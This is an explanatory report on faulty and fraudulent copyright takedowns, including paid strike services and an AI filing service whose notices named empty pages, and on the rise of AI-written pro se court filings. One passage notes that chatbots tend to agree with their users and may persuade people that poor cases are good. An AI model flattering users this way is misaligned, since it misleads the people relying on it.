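Content ID relies mainly on disputes to correct outdated or false entries, according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026). Rightsholders don't have to tell YouTube when a copyright expires. The paper, a preliminary draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, reports the results of the audit that Bechtold and colleagues had outlined earlier. The team uploaded 15,740 private videos, each a blank screen with music whose legal status they had already determined.

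One group of 790 videos contained public-domain classical works in recordings that the performers or their hosts had released under Creative Commons licenses. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so none of the videos should have drawn a claim, but 359 (45.4%) did. In those claims, the system usually identified the composition correctly but always matched the recording to someone else's. A pianist who posts her own performance of Bach could therefore lose the advertising income to a label that recorded another pianist. In 96% of the claims on these videos, the claimant had chosen to run advertisements, and few uploaders bother to contest that kind of loss.

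Some of the claims look worse than careless. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on this group, and a claim from it or one of its affiliates listed a piece by Haydn as Béla Bartók's. Haydn's music has been free for anyone to use for well over a century, but Bartók died in 1945, so his name makes a claim look much more plausible. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with false claims of ownership, though they could see only the labels on the claims and not the reasons behind them.

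Independent musicians are at a disadvantage both as claimants and as uploaders. A second group contained 4,000 commercial recordings, all under copyright. Content ID claimed about 90% of its major-label tracks of average popularity but only 58% of comparable independent ones. Some small labels may have chosen not to take part, since the fees can exceed the income. But an independent artist without access to Content ID gets no automatic share when others use her recordings, and can still receive a false claim on her own uploads.

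The 45.4% is the share of lawful videos that received a claim, not the share of Content ID claims that were wrong. It can be high even when few claims are wrong, if most claims fall on videos that do contain someone else's music. Classical music is also an unusually hard test, because hundreds of performers record the same notes. Because the team never disputed the claims it received as a creator would, the audit measures how exposed creators are to false claims, but not what they lose or how they respond.

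### Samantha Shokin's recording

Shokin had stronger grounds to object than most targets. Gault reports that she had already discovered that an electronic track with more than four million views used her voice. Loopmasters, a company that sells sound samples, had included her recording of the Bulgarian song in a pack without her knowledge, and DJs had used it in dozens of tracks. After she complained, Loopmasters agreed to pay her royalties. When Media Nov Records claimed the recording in October 2026, she had the original files and a company that could vouch for her.

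Media Nov runs 500 YouTube channels, and the four that 404 Media examined played looping electronic beats over AI-generated pictures. The company also sells copyright enforcement, including automated takedown requests and AI music recognition. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) attributes the claim against Shokin to this software. Media Nov did not answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue had matched her recording.

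Whether anyone committed perjury could depend on whether Media Nov represented the owner of another track, perhaps one that used the Loopmasters sample. If it did, its sworn statement that it acted for the owner of a right was true, and the mistake was in the unsworn part of the notice. If it had no such work, the sworn part was false as well.

Shokin filed two counter-notices, which news reports describe as appeals, and YouTube refused to forward either of them. In its second reply, YouTube said it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing and told her to contact the copyright holder, which in practice meant Media Nov. Section 512(g) doesn't require a target to explain her right to the material. YouTube added that requirement, and it has some reason to, because people send counter-notices that say only that they credited the owner, which is no defense. Because YouTube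 didn't forward Shokin's counter-notices, the ten-business-day period never began, and Media Nov never had to decide whether to sue. Her case was ordinary in this respect, since YouTube refused about three-quarters of counter-notices in the same way in late 2023.

Loopmasters wrote to Media Nov on Shokin's behalf but, like her, got no reply. Media Nov later said that both emails had gone to spam. When 404 Media wrote, Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes, saying the video "has not generated revenue or received views", although it had 125,000 views. YouTube restored the video about a day later. Media Nov gave up so easily that it was unlikely to have sued in federal court, so if YouTube had forwarded the first counter-notice, the video would probably have been back within three weeks without a reporter's help.

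Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer whom 404 Media consulted, said that many platforms simply restore material when the uploader asserts a right to it, because doing so carries no risk for them. The platform avoids risk if it waits out the statutory period and the claimant doesn't sue, but if it restores the material sooner, it takes a small risk on the uploader's behalf.

### A removal law without a counter-notice

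The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives the target even less recourse. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026 (FTC, 2026).

A platform can ignore a DMCA notice and defend itself in court if sued, but ignoring a notice under the Take It Down Act exposes it to civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If the platform removes something in good faith, the person who posted it has no claim against the platform, as Wilson Sonsini's *The Take It Down Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025) explains. The law firm ZwillGen adds that this protection applies even if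 the material turns out to be lawful. The Act has no counter-notice process, so a person who posted a lawful image can only use whatever appeal the platform offers.

There are strong reasons for fast removal. An intimate image can spread widely in hours, and a rule copied from section 512(g) would put it back online unless the victim filed a lawsuit within about two weeks. This is an argument against automatic restoration, but not against an independent review while the image stays down. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a 2025 post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the Act a speech-removal regime "with few safeguards" and warns of selective enforcement, pointing to President Trump's remark that he would use the law for himself. Contest rates will not show how many requests are false, because the Act gives targets no formal way to object that could be counted.

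### Are most uncontested claims correct?

Kupferschmid, representing rightsholders, told the senators that users file few counter-notices largely because so much of the reported material is clearly infringing, and that the counter-notice procedure is an adequate remedy for the rare mistake. Members of the Copyright Alliance had received counter-notices that said only "I'm sorry", gave obviously false names or claimed fair use without basis.

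For pirate sites this is surely right, since the operator of an illegal download site has no defense and no wish to supply an address. YouTube's own figures also give the argument some support. In late 2023, uploaders objected most to the removal tool that attracted the most bad requests:

| Removal tool | Requests that YouTube judged abusive or invalid | Removals that drew a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
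| Public webform | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a creator's videos | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform, for selected rightsholders | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Contest rates therefore seem to depend on accuracy, at least across tools, but Kupferschmid's testimony undercuts the claim that they depend on accuracy alone. He complained that long web forms, requests for proof and the fear of disclosure discourage small creators from sending valid notices. The greater demands of contesting a removal, which include a sworn statement, a home address and consent to a federal lawsuit, can presumably discourage uploaders with good defenses too.

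The two readings can be put into one equation. Let *e* be the error rate and *c* the share of wrong claims that uploaders contest successfully. If every successful dispute concerns a wrong claim, then

share of claims successfully disputed = *e* × *c*.

Uploaders successfully contested about 0.35% of Content ID claims in 2025. If every uploader with a wrong claim contested it and won, the error rate would also be 0.35%. If one in ten did, it would be 3.5%, and if one in a hundred did, 35%. Rightsholders in effect assume that the share of wrong claims successfully contested is high, and their critics assume that it is low. Resolving the disagreement requires a separate measurement of either that share or the error rate.

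YouTube could estimate *c* from its own records. Whenever it releases the claims from a faulty reference file, it could count how many of them uploaders had already disputed. The result would probably be too high, because disputes may have drawn attention to the file, but it would still be useful as an upper limit. Outsiders could estimate *e* by checking a random sample of undisputed claims by hand, as Urban and colleagues did with takedown requests, or by repeating the NBER audit with the kinds of video people ordinarily upload.

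Changing how risky or slow it is to object would test the deterrence explanation more directly. YouTube sped up appeals in 2022 by cutting the claimant's time to respond from 30 days to seven. Objections did not become more common, with uploaders disputing about 0.5% of claims in early 2021 and 0.41% in late 2023. However, the strike risk stayed the same, and the change affected only a stage that few people reach. A better experiment would remove the risk of a strike for a randomly chosen group of uploaders who had lost a dispute. If many more of them appealed and they kept winning at about the usual rate, uploaders with valid objections had been afraid to appeal. Kupferschmid's explanation would look much stronger if the additional appeals mostly failed.

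## False claims for hire and AI services that send takedown notices

Wrong takedown notices often come from error-prone programs, but some come from people who know the claim is false and file it to silence a critic, get a competitor banned or collect a ransom. Some of these people do it for paying clients. In late July 2026 YouTube closed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after three accounts complained about three of its videos, one of which showed designer handbags belonging to a politician's wife. *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), an investigation by Monitori and OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover corruption, describes how a reporter then wrote to one of the complainants, posing as a customer who wanted a news outlet's videos removed. The complainant replied almost at once, asking for a link to the channel so he could quote a price for closing it.

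### How the fraud works

A takedown notice needs no proof of ownership, so the crudest method is to name any page as the original. In spring 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, investigated Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with AI-written articles and gambling links. Within days Google removed the story from its search results because of a notice alleging that it was a word-for-word copy of an article in The Verge. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) points out that the Verge article was an unrelated piece about Google's efforts against manipulated search results. The sender used the name "US Hub" and has not been identified.

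In June Google removed a second Press Gazette story that criticized Clickout. This time someone using the name DRF Corporation claimed the magazine had copied a Reddit post, which was about something else. Presumably nobody at Google compared the story with the post, since anyone who did would have seen that the claim was false. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that DRF has filed more than 10,000 requests. Google restored both stories after a few days but never told Press Gazette that it had removed them.

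A backdated copy can survive that kind of check. The filer copies the target's article to their own site, gives the page an earlier date, and reports the real article as the copy. A reviewer who compares the two pages finds the same text on both, and the fake appears to be older. Alberto Fittarelli, who studies disinformation at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that setting up such a site is "almost trivial".

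On Facebook, someone filing a false claim may not need a website. Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright* reports on two creators who have sued in the Delhi High Court over false copyright strikes. The alleged method is to edit an old post to include a creator's new video, then report the creator for copying it. In a separate public interest case, covered in Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court seeks response from Centre, Meta on PIL*, the petitioner attributes the method to organized criminals.

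The filer also needs a name to file under. An invented name usually works, but a real owner's name may look more convincing. In October, Meta received six notices against the Instagram posts of The Dog Book, a Florida seller of photo books about dog breeds. All six named The Dog Book as the rights owner, so the bookseller appeared to be reporting its own pictures.

Claimants can also look credible by having a respected organization send their notices. Ukie, a trade body for the video game industry, sent takedowns for the old game *Cookie's Bustle* on behalf of a company named Graceware. The Video Game History Foundation looked into the rights with its lawyers and found no proof that the man making the claim owned the game. Ukie suspended the takedowns after the foundation showed it the evidence.

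A fraudster with access to a matching system can get posts blocked without writing takedown notices. Meta's Rights Manager works much like Content ID, letting approved users register videos and then block matching posts on Facebook and Instagram. Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta’s copyright protection tool but not creators?* reports that a creator named Kumar alleges scammers downloaded his videos, registered them as their own and used the tool to issue strikes against him. Kumar said he had applied for the tool three times and been refused without a clear reason, and the court compared the situation to giving the house key to the robber. Meta has to approve each user, but black-market sellers offer access.

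The last step is to accumulate strikes. Platforms close the accounts of repeat infringers, so a filer can get an account closed without winning a dispute if the platform accepts several claims before the target can reverse them. In Monitori's case, claims against three videos brought down everything the outlet had on YouTube. Days later, Facebook removed the outlet's page too, after a false claim from someone the reporters couldn't identify.

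Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, lost its Instagram page in a similar way. OCCRP traced one of the claims, against a post about a presidential decree on elections, to a gamer in Pakistan. The platforms eventually restored all of these accounts. The Delhi High Court is due to examine whether a platform may suspend an account over copyright strikes, according to Bar and Bench's *Can social media platforms suspend accounts based on copyright strikes?*. A trading educator brought the case after losing his Instagram account to strikes he says were fake.

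### What it costs

The man who answered Monitori's reporter called himself Aditya Singh and said he worked from India. He said his "agency" charged $3,000 to $5,000 to close a channel. He said he didn't advertise and found clients through referrals, although Waugh found other takedown services advertising on freelance job sites. Singh didn't know who wanted Monitori closed, because the order had come through another vendor. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video, or $1,140 for all three.

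The only evidence for the prices is his own statement. His connection to the complaints is better established, because the reporter found him through the email address in YouTube's notification.

The Dog Book's lawsuit describes a contractor who also tried to collect from both sides. According to Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, the bookseller accuses a rival, Remus Collection, of hiring someone to get it banned from Facebook and Instagram. In mid-October a man using the handle "Fix My Brand" told The Dog Book that a client was paying him $1,000 for the ban. He proposed that the bookseller take its pages offline for 30 hours so he could collect his fee and then withdraw the strikes. The Dog Book took its pages down one weekend, but he complained that they had come back after 18 hours and he hadn't been paid. The bookseller puts its losses at more than $600,000.

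No court has tested these allegations, and the defendants have not yet appeared. In Van der Sar's account, the main evidence that Remus ordered the strikes comes from the contractor, who answered "Yes" when The Dog Book listed Remus and its principals, and who forwarded messages that he said came from his client. He is a poor witness because he was trying to sell out one customer to another, but the six copyright notices exist regardless of who paid for them. As far as Van der Sar knows, this is the first US lawsuit against a vendor accused of selling takedowns as a service.

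Some filers have no client and instead demand money from the target. *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026), by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, reports that several creators have come to the group because scammers were holding their accounts to ransom. One Instagram user with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to get his account back, according to The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026). An influencer in Iraq said a scammer had wanted $3,000 to restore his content, plus $1,000 a month or $7,000 a year to leave him alone.

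### Which steps AI makes cheaper

The effect of AI varies considerably from step to step. The estimates in the table are based on what each step involves, because nobody appears to have measured the savings.

| Step | Does AI lower the cost? |
|---|---|
| Naming an unrelated page as the original | Hardly. Any web address will do. |
| Making a backdated copy | A little. Copying takes minutes, but a model could fill the rest of the fake site with plausible older articles. |
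| Posing as the owner | Hardly for the form itself, more if the platform asks questions by email. |
| Registering a stolen video | Hardly. The obstacle is Meta's approval, and scammers can buy access. |
| Accumulating strikes | Potentially a lot. An agent could run several accounts and file again after each refusal. |
| Bargaining with the target | Potentially a lot. An agent could carry on hundreds of conversations at once. |

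There is little sign so far that people who sell false takedowns use AI. OCCRP doesn't mention it in the Monitori case, and The Dog Book doesn't allege it. The contractor's messages in that case include the misspelling "1k doller", which suggests that he wrote them without a chatbot. In recent weeks someone has also reported The Dog Book's Facebook accounts more than 400 times for sexually explicit content, although they show only dogs and books about dogs. An AI agent, a simple script or a few paid people could have done this. The stock phrases in the notice against Press Gazette could have come from a model or an old template. People also repeatedly filed false notices against the British site Byline Times in 2023, before agents could do much of this work.

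A client who pays $3,000 to $5,000 for complaints against three videos is paying at least $1,000 per video. A notice needs only a few stock sentences, so the writing can't account for that price. The client is presumably paying for someone who knows which claims YouTube accepts, has accounts to file from, and keeps the client's name out of it. A chatbot that drafts better notices would do little to lower that price. An agent that could do the whole job might replace the contractor, if it didn't refuse.

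AI could matter more for small ransoms than for large jobs, such as a $5,000 job against a news outlet, which pay well enough without it. Suppose a scammer demands $50 and one target in ten pays, so each attempt brings in $5 on average. If an attempt takes an hour of someone's time at $6, the scammer loses $1. If an agent does the same work for $1, the scammer makes $4 and can repeat it for as long as the platform keeps accepting the claims. These numbers are invented, and some human scammers evidently find $50 worthwhile already. But the example suggests that cheap agents would mainly add attacks on people with little money, who have often not been worth the effort until now.

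In *Automating Extortion*, Davis, a law student at the University of North Carolina, sketches a full version of this scheme. One agent scans the internet for anything that vaguely resembles a protected work. A second picks vulnerable targets and drafts a demand letter for each, and a third handles the replies and adjusts its tactics based on what has worked before. The agents could do all of this while the person behind them sleeps. Davis presents the scheme as a prediction and gives no example of anyone doing it. Unlike in Singh's business, the sender may own a real copyright and exaggerate what it covers, which makes the letters harder to dismiss as fraud.

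Language models might also help a filer whose copyright claim has failed, by rewriting the same grievance under a different law in seconds. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, says that lawyers and private individuals have been citing two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the data protection regulation GDPR, to demand that it remove allegedly defamatory posts. Many of those complaints may be sincere, but someone who just wants a page removed can try one legal argument after another. Automattic doesn't say whether any of the complainants did this.

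### The Copyright Claims Board

A copyright troll makes money by threatening people with weak claims until they settle. In December 2026, EFF warned of a new tactic involving the Copyright Claims Board, the small-claims body Congress created in 2020. *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (Trendacosta, 2026) focuses on the target's right to opt out, which forces the claimant to go to a real court or drop the claim. Trendacosta says the right protects people "in theory", because it depends on instructions that should arrive with the claim and a reminder that should follow.

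University of Virginia Library's *Copyright small claims* warns that the Copyright Claims Board can enter a default judgment of up to $30,000 against a person who ignores a properly served notice. Fake copyright emails have been a common scam for years, so some recipients may well mistake a genuine notice for one.

In 2018, before the Board existed, EFF predicted that the law proposed to create it would give trolls a faster and cheaper way to extract settlements. *Where Are All the Trolls at the CCB?*, a post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, calls the prediction unfounded. The number of claims supports the post, at least on mass filing. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) counted just over 1,700 claims between June 2022 and February 2026, or about 39 a month, whereas Google's search engine receives millions of takedown requests a day. But the count excludes settlements that trolls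 collect just by threatening to go to the Board, and it doesn't show how many of the 1,700 claims were weak.

### Services that use AI

Unlike businesses that sell false claims, most filing services that use AI have real clients and usually real copyrights, so the main danger is carelessness. One such service, Tracer, sells an AI assistant called Flora, which looks for possible infringements, gathers evidence and recommends what to do. Tracer has filed notices for Nintendo against AI-generated pictures of Mario. Such pictures may not match any file Nintendo owns, so someone has to judge how similar they are and whether the law forbids them, which an ordinary matching program can't do.

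At Tracer, a person approves every action. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* predicts that companies will drop human approval as volumes grow, and says some AI systems are probably already sending notices on their own. The site's author runs a takedown service staffed by people and so competes with these companies, but they do face pressure to save money on reviewers, and matching programs have worked without human reviewers for years.

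Enforcity is the best-documented case of an AI service sending bad notices. It sells what it calls AI-driven copyright protection from $29 a month, mainly to people who publish on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Automattic began receiving Enforcity's notices around August 2025. By the end of the year, it had processed 838 Enforcity reports that it couldn't act on because the material they described did not exist on Automattic's services.

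Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy, told TorrentFreak that none of the reported links led to infringing material. Some pointed to static pages with no content. Others led to pre-filled searches on Automattic's services that returned no results. Automattic's staff still had to check each report by hand. At ten minutes per report, that would take about 140 hours.

WordPress.com received 2,431 notices in the same half-year, so the 838 reports would be 34% of the total if Automattic counted both the same way. It probably did, because its figures for late 2024 counted notices rather than links, both for the total and for the list of top senders. However, some of Enforcity's reports concerned WordPress VIP, a separate service for large organizations, and the total may leave those out. The true share could therefore be somewhat lower.

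Even so, Enforcity had an outsized effect. The top sender of late 2024, DMCA Force, sent 299 notices, or about 15% of the total. If half of Enforcity's reports are in the later total, they account for the entire increase of 415 notices over late 2024. If all of them are, the number from everyone else fell by about a fifth, from 2,016 to 1,593. Either case is hard to reconcile with a general surge in AI-generated notices, at least at WordPress.com.

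The case also doesn't show that AI caused the errors. Enforcity describes itself as AI-powered, and Automattic says AI generated the notices, but neither explains which part of the work the AI did. Between August and December, Enforcity sent five or six unusable reports a day, which one person with a template could manage. A program that builds a search address from a performer's name and reports it without opening the page would produce this kind of notice. A language model that had read the pages would probably have detected that they were empty. HBO's filing service made a similar mistake in 2013, when it reported a page of search results for "real estate agent".

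Automattic suspects that payment is the real cause, because some clients reward filing services for submitting reports whether or not they are legitimate. This may well be true of part of the industry, but it doesn't fit Enforcity's advertised price well, since a monthly subscriber pays no more when the company files an extra report. Enforcity could still gain from filing as many as possible, because customers who can't check the links may judge the service by the totals it advertises. It claims more than 350 million removals and a 99% success rate on its website, figures that TorrentFreak couldn't verify.

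In its reply to TorrentFreak, Enforcity did not directly address the complaint about content that didn't exist. It said any unusable reports had technical causes related to how the links were structured, and that it was refining its "AI validation safeguards". It also said it was working with Automattic and checking whether someone had sent past reports in its name without authorization. Someone could have, since it is easy to file under another name. But Blythe said Automattic had contacted Enforcity several times from September 2025 and was assured that the company would fix the problem, so an impostor probably doesn't explain most of the reports.

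Enforcity also said that Google had removed 95.6% of the links Enforcity had reported to it. That could be true and still be consistent with what happened at WordPress.com, since Enforcity may report mostly pirate sites to Google. Google's removal rate is also weak evidence of a sender's accuracy.

Enforcity was still sending hundreds of notices in January 2026. The notices stopped after further complaints from Automattic, whose staff had spotted the pattern because they read every notice. A service that relied on software to check notices could have kept receiving them indefinitely.

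## AI-written filings in courts and public agencies

Most of the evidence that AI has increased bad takedown notices comes from one company, Automattic. The evidence on lawsuits is much broader, because US federal courts record which parties have a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onward, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. The share of new cases involving a pro se litigant, a person without a lawyer, was about 11% for nearly two decades and 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

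| Period | Pro se cases per year | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints containing AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | 23,210 on average | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The case figures are for fiscal years, which end in September, and the AI figures are for calendar years. The increase seems to be continuing. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) gives 29,323 pro se cases for 2026 as of May. If that count began in October 2025, the full fiscal year would total roughly 44,000 to 50,000 at the same pace.

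Almost all of the increase comes from plaintiffs. Cases with a pro se plaintiff nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so the new cases mostly added to the total.

For the last column, Shah and Levy ran 200 random complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are rare. The 18% for early 2026 is 36 of 200 complaints, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. That figure mixes pro se complaints with lawyers' complaints, and the sample comes from a volunteer-filled archive that has few pro se cases. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, their share is higher than 18%.

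### Evidence that AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they could only compare the years before its release with the years after. Their argument rests on how steady the earlier figures were and on where self-representation increased. They split 86 types of lawsuit into two groups by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT. The pro se share rose sharply in the group where self-representation was already common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination cases. It barely changed in the other group, which includes patent and product liability cases. A chatbot is probably most useful in the first group, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened.

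But a rise in lawyers' fees could have produced a similar pattern, because people who can no longer afford a lawyer are most likely to go without one in the kinds of cases they could plausibly handle themselves.

In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) add prisoners, who presumably have little access to chatbots, as a comparison group. In each of 89 federal districts, the researchers tracked the pro se share of civilian cases against the pro se share of prisoners' petitions. The civilian share rose 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoner share between fiscal 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 points after they removed a trend that had begun earlier.

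This comparison rules out explanations that would have affected both groups in the same court, such as a new way of recording cases or a backlog. It doesn't rule out causes that affected only people outside prison, including lawyers' fees, the economy, and political events that prompt civil rights lawsuits. Prisoners are also an imperfect comparison group because about 90% of their cases are already pro se, which leaves little room for an increase. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with odds instead of percentages, and the gap remains. Some of the 6.6 points seems to come from a small fall among prisoners, since the civilian share rose by only 5.2 points.

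Two other findings in the same paper point more directly to the effort of writing as the cause. In California's small claims courts, where lawyers cannot appear and the claim is a one-page form, filings did not rise. If hardship or a greater willingness to sue were driving people to court, small claims filings would probably have risen too. In federal Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most cases, the pro se share fell from 6.4% to 4.0%.

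The timing also loosely fits. The gap between civilians and prisoners grew by only 0.3 points in fiscal 2023, reached 1.5 points in 2024, and jumped to 6.6 the next year, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 40 million to 150 million to 490 million. Many other things also grew over those three years, and Zhang and colleagues leave the exact cause open. They work for micro1, which makes tests of legal AI, but their court results don't depend on its products.

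AI is therefore the most likely cause of much of the increase, but nobody has shown how much of it AI caused. The US studies agree about the size of the increase partly because they all count the same cases from federal records.

### Who writes complaints with AI

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for AI in the complaints of pro se plaintiffs alone. The sample contained 12,842 complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2025, all in civil rights or a broad category called "other statutory", where self-representation had increased most. Each complaint received a score based on three features that are common in AI-written text:

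- sentences of similar length;
- words that language models tend to overuse;
- a varied vocabulary.

The method flags a complaint if its average rank on these features is above the 75th percentile. Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that the method also flagged. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely rather than on a court form, this left 13.9% as the likely effect of AI.

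The AI-flagged group includes some people whose own writing resembles AI text. The group makes up 406 of the 2,317 finished cases in the comparison, or 17.5%, so perhaps a fifth of its members did not use AI. The unflagged group must also include some people who used AI and then rewrote the text. Both errors tend to make the difference between the groups smaller than the real difference between AI users and non-users.

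Cohen-Sasson's results suggest that most AI-written complaints don't come from serial litigants, who have long troubled courts with one hopeless lawsuit after another and could use AI to file far more. First-time filers account for 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others. A plaintiff counts as "first-time" if their name hadn't appeared earlier in the sample, even if they had sued in another court. But this limitation affects both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Shah and Levy's preliminary check of last names also suggests that repeat filers account for only a small part of the overall increase.

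The flagged complaints did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0%. Plaintiffs won too rarely for a useful comparison, with about 3 wins in 47 judgments for the flagged complaints and about 28 in 333 for the others.

Part of the dismissal gap may come from timing. The figures cover only finished cases, and AI-flagged complaints are more common among recent filings. Recent cases that have already finished must have ended quickly, and dismissal is one of the quickest ways for a case to end. Shah and Levy compared cases that had at least 180 days to finish. Among those that finished in that time, the share that judges dismissed rose only from about 60% before AI to 63% after. This small rise is compatible with the gap, because if one complaint in six is AI-flagged and such complaints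 have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by little more than one point.

Like WordPress.com's rejection rate, a dismissal rate is not an error rate. Judges dismiss some cases because the plaintiff chose the wrong court or stopped responding, and a person with a real grievance can do either.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the worse results. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, while language models are better at supplying legal references. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But a chatbot can't supply facts about the plaintiff's life that the plaintiff hasn't given it. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases that nobody would have written up before. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which may convince some people that a poor case is a good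 one. The data can't separate these explanations, and they call for different remedies. Better instructions could help with missing facts, but not with a case that has no legal basis.

### Invented citations

The additional citations are worse than useless if the cited cases don't exist. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and numbers, and judges have fined people for citing them. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* mentions a database of court cases in which AI use came to light, often because of an invented citation. The database contained 1,353 cases when the article appeared in 2026, and 804 were pro se. Lawyers presumably account for most of the other 549, so legal training doesn't reliably prevent the mistake.

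These counts include only people who were caught, so they can't be turned into an error rate. Pro se litigants took part in about 100,000 new federal civil cases between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Even if all 804 database cases were among them, they would make up less than 1%. The true share is probably higher, because a case enters the database only if someone checks the citation, finds that it is false and puts this on record, and the database's maintainers then hear about it.

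Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson checked whether the citations in their samples were real. Shah and Levy plan to, and the study would be fairly simple. Researchers could look up every citation in a random sample of complaints and compare the complaints that contain AI text with those that don't. Until someone does this, the best evidence of how often fake citations appear is judges' reports. The social courts of the German state of Hesse, for example, say that faulty references to case law are "not rare" in AI-written briefs.

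Legal research by newer models is still unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model on the Legal Research Bench test met every requirement on 55% of the tasks in October 2026, up from 48% in July. A model can fail a task without inventing anything, but people who rely on a free chatbot may be using a weaker model than the best one tested.

A filing that cites an invented case may still describe a real grievance. A worker whose employer underpaid her, for example, may support her claim with a case that does not exist. The employer's lawyer still has to search for that case, and the judge has to decide how much of her argument remains without it.

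### More entries per case

Every motion, response, order or hearing adds an entry to the docket, the court's running record of a case. Shah and Levy counted the entries from the first 180 days of each pro se case in 54 federal districts. By the second quarter of 2025, the average court had 158% more of these entries than before AI.

This figure combines two changes. The number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, or 38%, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87%:

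1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58.

More than half of the additional work therefore comes from the increase in the number of cases rather than from more work per case. The 158% figure already includes that increase, though 404 Media presents it as a further burden. Entries per case also rose by 23% where the parties had lawyers, and Shah and Levy suspect that lawyers are using AI too.

So far, the courts have not visibly slowed down. The share of pro se cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as it was from 2015 to 2019. This measure would miss delays that appear later in a case, and it doesn't show whether judges are working longer hours or spending less time on each filing.

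### Surges in other public services

For other institutions, the best collection of evidence is the dataset of 84 surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues compiled from 11 jurisdictions, starting from 2,288 candidate services proposed by a language model. They included a surge only if AI could make the service easier to use in a specific way, such as by drafting a complaint, and if official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand. A claim that AI was to blame was not enough on its own.

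Language models did most of the searching and coding, and an author reviewed the results. Fewer than one in twenty candidates qualified. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

In 87% of the cases, the cause was easily generated text from a language model rather than agents working through government portals. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Most of the people behind the surges seem to have acted in good faith. The exceptions include people who submitted AI-generated medical certificates to support disability claims in Brazil, and organized campaigns that filed freedom of information requests or challenges to voters' registrations in bulk.

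The dataset includes only cases in which someone blamed AI, so it can't be used to test whether AI was to blame. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI, so their judgments may not be independent. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT. The researchers make no claim about how common such surges are or how much of them AI caused.

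### German social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance, are a good place to look for whether AI increases filings by making them easier to write, because claimants face few other obstacles. They pay no court fees, don't need a lawyer, and don't have to cover the agency's costs if they lose. A US federal lawsuit, by comparison, costs $405 to file. Some of these courts have blamed AI for most of their recent growth in cases, but others are more cautious in their reports.

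*Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026), the annual report of Hesse's higher social court, shows that new cases at the state's seven lower social courts rose by almost 20% in 2025, from 17,067 to 20,330. In the first quarter of 2026, new cases were 46% higher than a year earlier. The court's president attributes the number of cases to a weak economy and the rising cost of living rather than to AI, and expects benefit reforms to push it higher. He does blame AI for the length and poor quality of the briefs.

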